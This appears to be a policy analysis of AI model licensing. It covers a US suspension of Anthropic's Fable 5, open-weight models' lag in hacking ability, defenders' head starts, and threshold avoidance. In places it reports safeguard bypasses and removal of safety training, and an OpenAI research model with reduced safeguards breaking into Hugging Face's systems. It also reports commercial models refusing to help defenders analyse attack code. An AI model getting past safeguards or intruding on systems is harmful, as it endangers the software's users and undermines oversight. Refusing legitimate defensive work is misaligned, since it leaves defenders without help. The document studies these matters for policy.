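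These volumes are rough. OpenRouter reported 44.6 trillion tokens for the week before Fable 5's launch and 47.1 trillion for the week of the launch, according to Hwang of DigitalToday, while the article gives 24 and 29 trillion. OpenRouter's total counts both the text models receive and the text they write, and the article seems to cover only the most popular models. The article also implies that Chinese models handled more than twice as many tokens as American ones in the last week of June. A Nikkei report based on OpenRouter data, which KrASIA republished as *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*, put their lead at 78%. The article may therefore overstate how far American developers had fallen behind, though the jump in Z.ai's traffic is too large to be an error of this kind.

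### Cheaper models had been gaining since the winter

Chinese models were gaining share on OpenRouter long before any American model was restricted. They handled more than 30% of traffic every week from 8 February, compared with an average of 11% the year before, according to CNBC figures in The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), which counts traffic differently, reports a rise from 15% to 52% in the year to mid-April. Z.ai already had 6% by Codesota's count, close to the share that *Quantitative Analysis* gives its GLM-5.2 model in late June. Part of Z.ai's apparent breakthrough may therefore have been a recovery from a weak spring.

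Price explains much of this rise. GLM-5.2 cost about a tenth as much per token as Fable 5 and a fifth as much as Opus 4.8. Before the suspension, American developers had already been moving customers from flat subscriptions to usage-based pricing. Hwang reports that Amazon, Walmart and other large companies responded by capping their staff's use of AI or steering them to cheaper models. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, moved much of its work to GLM and another Chinese model, Kimi. Its chief executive said in late June that this and other steps had nearly halved its AI spending. Nikkei attributes the rise to both price and the risk of further government orders, but its main example is about price.

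According to *Quantitative Analysis*, GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens per task, roughly as many as Opus 4.8, while GPT-5.5 used 16,000. A customer who switched from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2 would therefore save less on these tasks than the prices per token suggest, and would add more tokens to Z.ai's total than they removed from OpenAI's.

Usage after the restrictions ended also suggests that price influenced users' choices. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the most-used model on the platform in mid-September. Luna is the cheapest version of the model that OpenAI had held back in June. It costs $1 per million input tokens, a tenth of Fable 5's launch price. An American developer with a suitable product could evidently win back this kind of customer within weeks, even after a short delay in releasing it.

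OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. They are mostly cost-conscious independent developers and start-ups, according to Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*, and a free offer can move the totals sharply within a week. They also chose a service whose main attraction is easy switching. OpenRouter warns that its figures exclude traffic on AI developers' own services, which is how Anthropic's subscribers would normally have used Fable 5.

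Vercel, an American software company, runs a similar gateway for companies' finished products and estimates spending as well as tokens. According to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), open-weight models handled 29% of its tokens in June, up from 11% in April, but accounted for less than 4% of spending. Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, while OpenAI's rose by almost 3 points. By July, Anthropic's share was back at 65.1%, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*.

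These figures are weak evidence that customers with expensive work went to another large American company for a few weeks and then came back. Anthropic's share had also been about 61% in April, when none of its models were suspended. Fable 5 also had little time to become important. In its first four days, it received 22 requests on Vercel's gateway for every 100 that went to Opus 4.8.

Vercel reported in August that open-weight models' share of spending had more than doubled in July, to 8.6%. Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model, was on sale throughout July, so that month's increase was not caused by customers being unable to buy it.

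### The developers who lost Fable 5

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed individual programmers, which market share data cannot do. Programmers on GitHub submit changes to a project as pull requests, which the project's owner can accept, or "merge". Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can label the work it helps produce with the name of the model used. Many pull requests are public, so Hua could use these labels to see which Claude model had helped with them.

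Hua found 297 developers who had submitted at least one pull request naming Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension. The model labels on their pull requests changed within a day of the suspension order.

| Period | Share of these developers' Claude-labelled pull requests naming Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 available, June | 82.3% |
| Fable 5 suspended | 0.9% |
| Fable 5 available again, 2–15 July | 26.9% |

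During the suspension, 74.6% of their Claude-labelled pull requests named Opus 4.8. Most of this work therefore stayed with Anthropic, whose model the government had restricted.

The labels appear only on work done with Claude, so a developer who switched entirely to GLM-5.2 would stop producing labelled pull requests. Hua also counted all the pull requests these developers submitted, labelled or not, and found no slowdown. They averaged 4.8 a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. Some of them may have done this work with another company's model.

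The low figure for July does not show that the suspension drove away three-quarters of Fable 5's users. Hua selected developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days, when many people were presumably trying it out. Their use would probably have fallen anyway, and the new limits and charges gave them further reasons to use it less.

The study mainly tested whether losing the better model made developers less productive. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test that uses programming problems from real projects, Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. Hua compared the 297 developers with 8,908 others who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5, to account for anything that affected all Claude users on the same day.

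Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 4.3, so the true effect could be zero. Hua also examined five occasions in 2026 when developers chose to upgrade to a newer Claude model. The combined estimate for those upgrades was a fall of 0.9 points in the merge rate, which was also not statistically significant.

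Merging is a crude measure of productivity. Before Fable 5 came out, about 93% of these developers' pull requests were already being merged within a week, which left little room for improvement. In a sample Hua checked, the developer who wrote the pull request had also merged it in 95% of cases, usually without anyone else's approval. A better model might have produced cleaner code or saved hours of work without changing the merge rate. Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give AI tasks the older model could already handle, which seems likely given how few of their requests failed.

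This result has two possible implications for displacement. If an 11-point difference on a benchmark hardly affects everyday work, a licence that delays a new model by a few months hardly harms most programmers and gives them little reason to leave the licensed company. But programmers who do not need the best model can also manage with a slightly weaker Chinese one at a fifth of the price, and many of them might switch to it with or without a licence.

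Neither dataset gives a leakage rate. OpenRouter's figures include rival developers but don't show which users moved between them. Hua followed the same people but could identify only Anthropic's models. A useful study would need the full usage records of people who had been using Fable 5, including their use of other companies' services.

### A sudden order and a standing licence

The June order was more disruptive than most proposed licences would be. A licence such as the one in Schiff's MONITOR Act would normally hold a model back before release, so customers would not lose a product they were already using. If the criteria were public and the regulator decided on time, customers would also have less reason to keep a Chinese model in reserve in case Washington acted suddenly. To the extent that such fears led customers to switch in June, a predictable licence would cause less displacement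 than the order did.

In other respects, the suspension probably understates the displacement that licensing would cause. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies could have built products around it. Anthropic told customers that it was working to restore access as soon as possible, and many could reasonably wait. If a licence delayed every new model by six months, customers would have a reason to rebuild their software around a competitor's model and the time to do it.

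Opus 4.8 also made the suspension much less disruptive for users, because it was less than three weeks old when the order came and no rule restricted it. If licensing were slow, the newest model that a licensed company could sell might be many months old, while unlicensed developers kept releasing better ones. The suspension provides no evidence of how many customers would stay in that case. It does show that the scope of a restriction matters, because much of the displaced work stayed with the developer when the government withdrew only one of its models.

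All these figures describe ordinary use, most of it programming. The government was worried about hacking, and one attacker switching models would not show up among 32 trillion tokens. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. It reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If it is right, anyone who wanted to repeat the Amazon researchers' work could have used a different model before, during or after the suspension. However, the comparison covered only the technique in Amazon's report. Someone who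 got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have had abilities much closer to those of Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely.

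## Whether dangerous uses can move to open-weight and foreign models

A hacker whom American AI companies turn away can download a Chinese model that is roughly four to seven months behind theirs and refuses very little. A licence cannot prevent that, but it may keep the newest abilities from most attackers for those months, while security staff use them to find and fix weaknesses. How much the delay helps depends on how fast they work and how many of them get access. The effect in biology is much less certain, because the main evaluators have not published a lag for it.

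### How far behind open-weight models are

Evaluators usually measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by giving both the same tests. If the open model does as well as a closed one released five months earlier, it is five months behind.

Epoch AI, a research institute, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models in general ability by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, according to its *Open-weight models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found longer lags. It estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was level with an OpenAI model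 from December.

The choice of tests probably explains some of the disagreement, since developers can tune a model to do well on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, estimates that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. It also warns that some private tests may overstate the lag, because outside companies that host open models do not always run them well.

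Leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks and the higher one from simulated attacks on whole networks, which the institute considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The newest estimate, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August.

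| Evaluator | Published | Ability | Model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Best open-weight models | 4 months |
| The Decoder, reporting CAISI | May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
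| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

A model can be close to the best overall but far behind at hacking. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July, ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for text on Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But in 41 tests of writing exploits, it never wrote the most serious kind, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best closed models did so in an average of 20 of the tests, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

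Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small company's network in one of ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete it only three months earlier. The best closed models now succeed six or seven times in ten, but an attacker who can make many attempts may not need a reliable model. Nobody was defending the simulated network, however, so real companies should be harder targets.

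GLM-5.3 is even more capable. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) liken it to Mythos Preview because both can build complete exploits without human help. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Barry's estimate puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of early 2026. This implies that it is somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that April.

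Closed models have also improved since April. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into a better-protected simulated network in every completed run, by routes its designers had not planned. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Attackers who rely on models from developers not covered by licensing will probably lack these newest abilities for some months, whatever those developers release next.

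### The evidence on biology

Leading models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions and solving laboratory problems in biology and chemistry, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It is therefore important to know how far open-weight and foreign models lag behind them in biology, but the published tests mostly don't measure this. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did. It did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result is evidence about the model's safeguards, not its ability.

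OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes a more direct test from August 2025. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss model, the company trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. That version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high biological risk.

The result is reassuring about gpt-oss, but it is more than a year old, and other developers' models have improved a lot since. The lag in general ability is also a poor guide to the lag in biology, since Kimi K3 was much worse at hacking than its general ability suggested. The claim that a dangerous user can easily find a substitute is therefore well supported for much hacking but largely untested for biology.

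### What a developer loses when it publishes the weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests, limit how many requests each customer sends, close accounts, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the company can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded.

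Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights on safety grounds. A researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI believed this was a first for a Chinese developer, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The company said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring normally run on the developer's servers, so only the refusal training comes with a downloaded copy.

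That safety training is fairly weak. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of those techniques worked on Anthropic's protected models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused to develop an exploit in CAISI's ten trials. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that removed the safety training from one of Meta's models with less than $200 of computing.

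A licence for releasing weights can achieve only a limited amount, because the authority can test the model that a developer submits but not the altered versions that other people will make from it. Gomes objects that retraining can also strip the safeguards from closed models when the developer sells a service for customising them. However, the company running that service can notice this and end the customer's access.

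Foreign regulation does not fill this gap. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese companies had registered more than 700 models with their government by the end of 2025, and that each public service must pass a security assessment first. But as Commey notes, these rules give Beijing no power to recall a copy held abroad.

The fourth premise, that the activity is riskier in the place it moves to, therefore holds for an attacker who needs help with something GLM-5.3 can do, because a more capable model is of little use to someone who cannot get that help from it. An attacker who needs help with something beyond GLM-5.3's ability is worse off after moving to it.

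Even without a licensing requirement, many attackers have reason to leave American companies, because those companies already try to block them. Licensing would mainly displace people who could have got help from a covered company if the requirement hadn't made it stricter or slower.

### How licensed models help train unlicensed ones

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer never sees the stronger model's weights and will not reproduce everything that model can do, but it avoids much of the work of finding out how to produce good answers. Since the developer only needs to be able to query the model, a licensed company can end up helping an unlicensed competitor just by serving customers.

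The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. This is possibly because American companies block most requests for exploits, which leaves few such answers to copy. If so, a licence that made companies strengthen these safeguards would also slow the spread of hacking ability to unlicensed models.

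A delay in releasing the stronger model could have the same effect. Suppose a closed model would go on sale in January and a competitor would need five months to distil it, finishing in June. If the licensing authority held the model back until April, the competitor would finish in September. But a competitor that relied on its own research would still finish in June.

It is uncertain how much Chinese developers rely on distillation, so this benefit could be large or almost nothing. In Commey's model, the rates at which skilled attackers find a substitute by each route add up to 0.95 a year, which gives an average wait of 1.05 years. If distillation contributed 0.30 of that total, blocking it would lengthen the average wait by about six months, to 1.54 years.

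### Skilled attackers, casual misusers and ordinary customers

Skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can remove safeguards and pay for hardware, and the price of running a model is not much of an obstacle. UK AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two older Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These groups mainly have to wait until a model not covered by licensing is good enough. Some states may already have an equivalent model, in which case restricting American models would not hinder them and may deprive defenders of useful tools.

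Casual misusers have less skill and patience. Most cannot run the largest models, since Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied posts from 2023 to early 2025 on a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. Even there, the steep learning curve and the models' weaker performance put people off.

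Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year. Casual misusers can also avoid needing their own hardware by using a website that runs an open-weight model for them. The main obstacle is then whatever screening the host does, though the licensing authority can at least find hosts in its own territory.

Ordinary customers can switch most easily, often by changing a setting. Some switched for lower prices long before the June suspension, while members of the Reddit forum valued privacy and liked having a model that nobody could change or take away.

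A licence that delays dangerous abilities would probably hold back casual misusers longest, skilled attackers for less time and ordinary customers hardly at all.

### Whether a licence hides the risk or delays it

Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restriction pushes people out of the authorities' sight. This argument is strongest where the alternatives are easy to reach. Free tools already let people run small models on a home computer, and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than two million by 2025. Gomes expects fewer people to leave if governments also offer subsidised access to monitored services, but accepts that those who want to avoid supervision would still do so. Gomes would rather leave weights open and build safeguards into chips, though such safeguards are not yet available for most hardware.

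An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that it is already too late to reserve these abilities for well-intentioned users. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that restrictions make foreign governments and companies see American AI as unreliable. They cite a Japanese developer that advertised its new model as free of export-control risk. The advertisement shows that the developer saw an opportunity, but not how many customers it won or whether any of them were dangerous.

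The best example of a restriction hurting defenders comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model, which the company was testing with reduced safeguards, broke into Hugging Face's systems. Staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack code. They completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers, as Commey recounts. Without an open-weight model, the investigation would have been slower. But the refusals came from the companies' own safeguards, and a licence could require companies to make exceptions for verified security teams.

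Supporters of a licence reply that even a temporary delay is valuable. UK AISI describes the lag as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. The supporters' main evidence is the first months of Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 appeared, according to Fasano and colleagues. Anthropic restricted the model voluntarily, so the case shows what a delay can achieve but doesn't show that a licence was needed. A licence would matter more for a developer that wanted to release a similar model to everyone at once.

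Both arguments can be right, but about different periods. Restriction can keep an ability from most attackers until a model not covered by licensing catches up. After that, restriction mainly affects people who follow the rules, and Gomes's objection becomes much stronger.

### What a six-month lag is worth

Suppose a new model can find a set of serious software flaws, and an open-weight model will be able to find them six months later. If the developer releases the new model to everyone, attackers and defenders start looking for the flaws at the same time, and the software is exposed until the defenders have fixed it. If selected defenders get the model first, they have a six-month head start on attackers.

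| Defenders | Time needed | Exposure if everyone gets the model now | Exposure with the six-month lag | Exposure avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, with early access | 4 months | 4 months | None | 4 months |
| Slow, with early access | 9 months | 9 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Fast, without early access | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | None |

The lag shortens exposure more for slow defenders than for fast ones, because slow defenders use all of it. Their exposure falls from nine months to three, but that may help very little if attackers can do all the damage they want in a week. Defenders without early access are still exposed for the same four months, starting later.

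These figures assume that everyone knows exactly how long the work will take. Commey gives a formula for uncertain times. If attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ a year, defenders finish at a rate of μ, and the public gets the model after τ years, the probability that a defender finishes before either event is:

P = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If attackers need six months on average and public release comes after six months, defenders who need four months on average have a 55% chance of finishing in time. Those who need nine months have a 32% chance. In Commey's own example, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A one-year head start then succeeds only 11% of the time, and a longer one hardly helps.

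A security fix protects users only once they have installed it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. The published fixes showed where the flaws were. Finding 10,000 vulnerabilities is therefore only a first step, and rushing to publish fixes could help attackers where updates reach users slowly.

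In this example, a licence could delay attackers by about six months at most. The delay would be only two months if the authority cleared the model for general release after two months and its safeguards failed, and the licence would add no delay if the developer would have kept the model from the public for six months anyway.

### Commey's model of withholding

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* weighs the harm done by skilled attackers and casual misusers against the protection defenders provide and the ordinary benefits of access. It assumes that people find substitutes at random times but at a steady average rate, that a substitute either works fully or not at all, and that skilled attackers can remove any safeguard from open weights.

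Commey's main mathematical result is that restriction gives skilled attackers an advantage in access over defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster, as they do in the baseline. In that case, an immediate release would add more to defenders' ability than to skilled attackers'. But it would also give casual misusers almost all the ability they had lacked, so the result does not settle whether to release.

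Commey then scored the four release policies, with higher scores being better, and repeated the exercise for 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Baseline score | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards immediately | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
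| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The shares depend on which combinations Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases when the assumptions varied over a narrow range and in 32.3% over a wide one. Its share also rose from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of the range for casual misuse to 38.2% in the highest. The same model could be used to defend opposite policies, depending on whether someone worries mainly about casual misuse or about states.

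A licensing authority could not simply adopt the option that performed best in the baseline. That option gives defenders a head start of 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed. If a developer the licensing rules don't cover publishes a comparable model after six months, the head start ends then, regardless of the licence terms.

The model also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, which fits theft better than it fits open-weight releases. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, everyone could download it on the same day. The advantage goes to whoever puts it to use first. A critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* expects attackers to be first, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. According to Commey, nobody has yet measured how long defenders need to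 turn access into working protection.

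## How developers can stay outside a licensing threshold

A licence that covers only some developers needs a threshold, meaning an amount of computation, revenue or spending above which the licence applies. Developers know the threshold and can plan to stay below it. The cheapest ways are to give a smaller model more computation when it answers and to build on a model that someone else trained. Many developers already do both for commercial reasons, and there is no good evidence that any of them did so to escape a law. Moving abroad costs far more and achieves less, because most of these laws apply wherever people use the product.

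### Where the thresholds are

Most frontier AI laws start from training computation, measured in operations (single additions or multiplications). The American laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Biden's 2023 executive order used that figure, and it remains the reference point for most state bills, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules by the think tank CSIS. Some laws then use revenue or spending to decide which developers have heavier duties.

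| Rule | Computation | Revenue or spending | Foreign developers | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| EU AI Act, basic duties | At least 10²³ | None | Covered if they offer the model in the EU | Exempt from some documentation |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk class | 10²⁵, or designation by the EU's AI Office | None | Covered if they offer the model in the EU | Not exempt |
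| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Over 10²⁶ | Heavier duties above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending; heaviest above $5 billion and $10 billion | Covered if they operate in US commerce | Covered |

The FRONTIER Act's dollar figures cover the previous 36 months and include a developer's affiliates, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Developers above these thresholds would have to publish documents, report incidents or undergo audits. Under Schiff's MONITOR Act, developers above the threshold would have to wait for approval, which would give them more reason to stay below it. All three bills before Congress in December could change, and FRONTIER's sponsors had already changed its thresholds once by July.

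CSIS cites Epoch AI estimates from May 2026 that put about fifteen models between the European figure of 10²⁵ operations and the American figure of 10²⁶, and only three above 10²⁶ (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5). CSIS concludes that the California and New York thresholds would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That list is probably too short, because leading developers rarely publish how much computation they use in training, and outside estimates therefore miss some models. Anthropic, for example, published a compliance framework under California's law in December 2025, although none of its models is among the three. A regulator that relied on public information would also have trouble working out which developers were covered.

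The White House's voluntary framework instead uses a classified test of hacking ability. Because developers don't know the threshold, they can't aim just below it, but they also can't plan for it. ARI (2026) complained in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria".

Publishing the test would create a different problem. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a developer under regulation, the developer gains by not looking for one. Governments get much of what they know about these abilities from developers' own tests, so the loss of those tests could be serious.

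*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the voluntary framework also exempts open-weight models made by American companies. A company could therefore avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, but it would give up much of its income from selling access and could never withdraw the model. Nobody has shown that a company published weights for this reason. The exemption is still hard to defend on safety grounds, because it rewards the kind of release that is less reversible.

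### A rich laboratory with no sales

Revenue is a poor guide to what a laboratory can build. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion in 2025, before it had released a product. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan published on 2 June as a discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would have missed a company like that. It counted a company as a "frontier developer" only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California, New York and Illinois apply a revenue test only to the heavier duties, so the federal draft was weaker than the state laws it would have overridden.

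The July bill removed the revenue requirement from its lowest tier. A laboratory now becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that will exceed 10²⁶ operations, whether or not it sells anything. The bill also added a test of AI spending, and the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts that spending regardless of how the company treats it in its accounts. A developer therefore cannot bring its spending below $1 billion by recording a training run as a long-term investment.

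This closed only part of the gap, because the heavier duties apply only to developers with both high spending and high revenue. Suppose a laboratory spends $3 billion over three years, earns nothing and keeps its model to itself. It would have to report serious incidents, and the government could halt its model in an emergency. But it would not have to publish a safety framework, undergo an audit or register until its revenue over 36 months passed $50 million. It also would not have to produce a transparency report until it made a model available to others. Congress could cover such a laboratory fully by making spending of $1 billion sufficient by itself.

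The July text also allows the regulator to raise the thresholds but not to lower them. Raising them makes sense as computation gets cheaper and a growing number of ordinary companies pass 10²⁶. But better algorithms could let developers build an equally dangerous model with less computation, and the regulator could not cover that model without a new law. The EU's AI Office can designate a model below 10²⁵ directly. An early version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general propose covering smaller developers, subject to the legislature's approval, but legislators dropped that provision.

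### Stopping just below the threshold

Under a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10²⁶ could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵. It would give up a tenth of its computation but probably lose very little ability, since each further improvement takes a much larger increase in computation. A developer that planned to use 10²⁷ would have to give up nine-tenths. Staying under the threshold is therefore a realistic option for companies near it but not for the leaders, who will pass any fixed threshold if training runs keep growing.

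Companies avoid crossing thresholds in tax enforcement. Spain's tax agency monitors companies more closely once their annual revenue exceeds €6 million. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) found an unusual cluster of companies reporting revenue just below that figure. The cluster was larger in industries whose sales leave a paper trail, where closer monitoring is more likely to catch evasion. The companies' reported costs suggested that many were under-reporting sales rather than selling less.

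In France, many labour laws start to apply when a company has 50 employees, and companies cluster just below that size. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated that these laws cost companies the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would. So even a modest burden can lead companies to stay small.

Researchers found these clusters because they had records of thousands of companies. Eighteen AI models are far too few to show a similar pattern, and outside estimates of training computation are often too rough to distinguish 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations from 1.1 × 10²⁶. Fifteen of the eighteen are below the American threshold, but this is weak evidence of avoidance because most developers are behind the leaders at any time. Outsiders would probably not know if a developer had stopped just short of 10²⁶ to avoid a law.

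### Spending computation on answers instead of training

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and usually does better with more time. A developer can therefore train a smaller model and use more computation on each answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent model of this kind. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but would almost certainly have escaped SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed that month. A few months later, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in those subjects.

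The cost of using a smaller model to stay under a training-computation threshold depends on how many answers people want. Suppose a small model has to run ten times as long per answer to match a large one, which raises the cost of an answer from 1 cent to 10 cents. A company serving a billion answers would pay an extra $90 million, perhaps more than it saved on training, while an attacker who needs a thousand would pay an extra $90. The threshold may therefore work tolerably for mass-market products but miss a dangerous use that needs only a few very good answers.

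Developers have moved in this direction. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training computation than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was getting faster improvements from the later stages of training. That commercial reason is enough to explain the change, which would not have removed OpenAI from the FRONTIER Act's coverage, since GPT-4.5 had already passed 10²⁶. But it could have taken GPT-5 itself outside the definition of a frontier model, in which case OpenAI would not have had to publish a report on it.

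Training is also becoming harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count failed runs that it had to restart, or the computation used to generate synthetic training data. FRONTIER's definition includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) but does not mention synthetic data. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and 3 × 10²⁵ to produce its data could argue that it was below the threshold. A regulator could settle such questions by rule, but would have to keep doing so as methods changed.

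### Building on somebody else's model

A company can avoid most training costs by fine-tuning an open-weight model, which means training it further for a new purpose. The company is limited to models that other developers publish, which are usually some months behind the frontier. Plenty of companies and hobbyists fine-tune anyway because it is cheap, and many of the models on Hugging Face are altered versions of others. This is the most widely used of the routes, although developers have reasons to take it besides avoiding a license.

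The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 10²⁶ operations, another company could add 3 × 10²⁵ without becoming a provider, even though a model trained from scratch with that much computation would be at three times the threshold for the systemic-risk class. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the AI Office might not accept an obvious attempt to exploit it.

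FRONTIER adds together the computation from the original training run and from any later work that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The July text is not clear about whether the original run counts against a developer who modifies someone else's model. If it does, a student who spends $100 altering a very large open-weight model could become a frontier developer. If only the developer's own computation counts, a company could add almost 10²⁶ operations to a Chinese model and have no obligations under FRONTIER.

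State legislators have tried to cover derived models and mostly given up. SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuned models that cost at least $10 million in computation. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from larger ones at a cost of at least $5 million, probably because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model. According to CSIS, singling out distillation would have left out small, powerful models made in other ways. The final law does not mention distillation.

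### Splitting the company

A developer could divide its research among several companies so that none of them spends enough to reach a threshold. It would have to pay for the restructuring and run one project across several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt this would work, because courts and regulators have dealt with the same tactic in other fields. Banking regulators look at who controls a group of companies, for example, and labour law can treat connected businesses as a single employer. So few companies can build frontier models that people would notice if one suddenly split into three.

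They give no example of an AI developer trying this. Dividing ownership would also do little to help a developer avoid a computation threshold, because it does not reduce the number of operations used to train a model.

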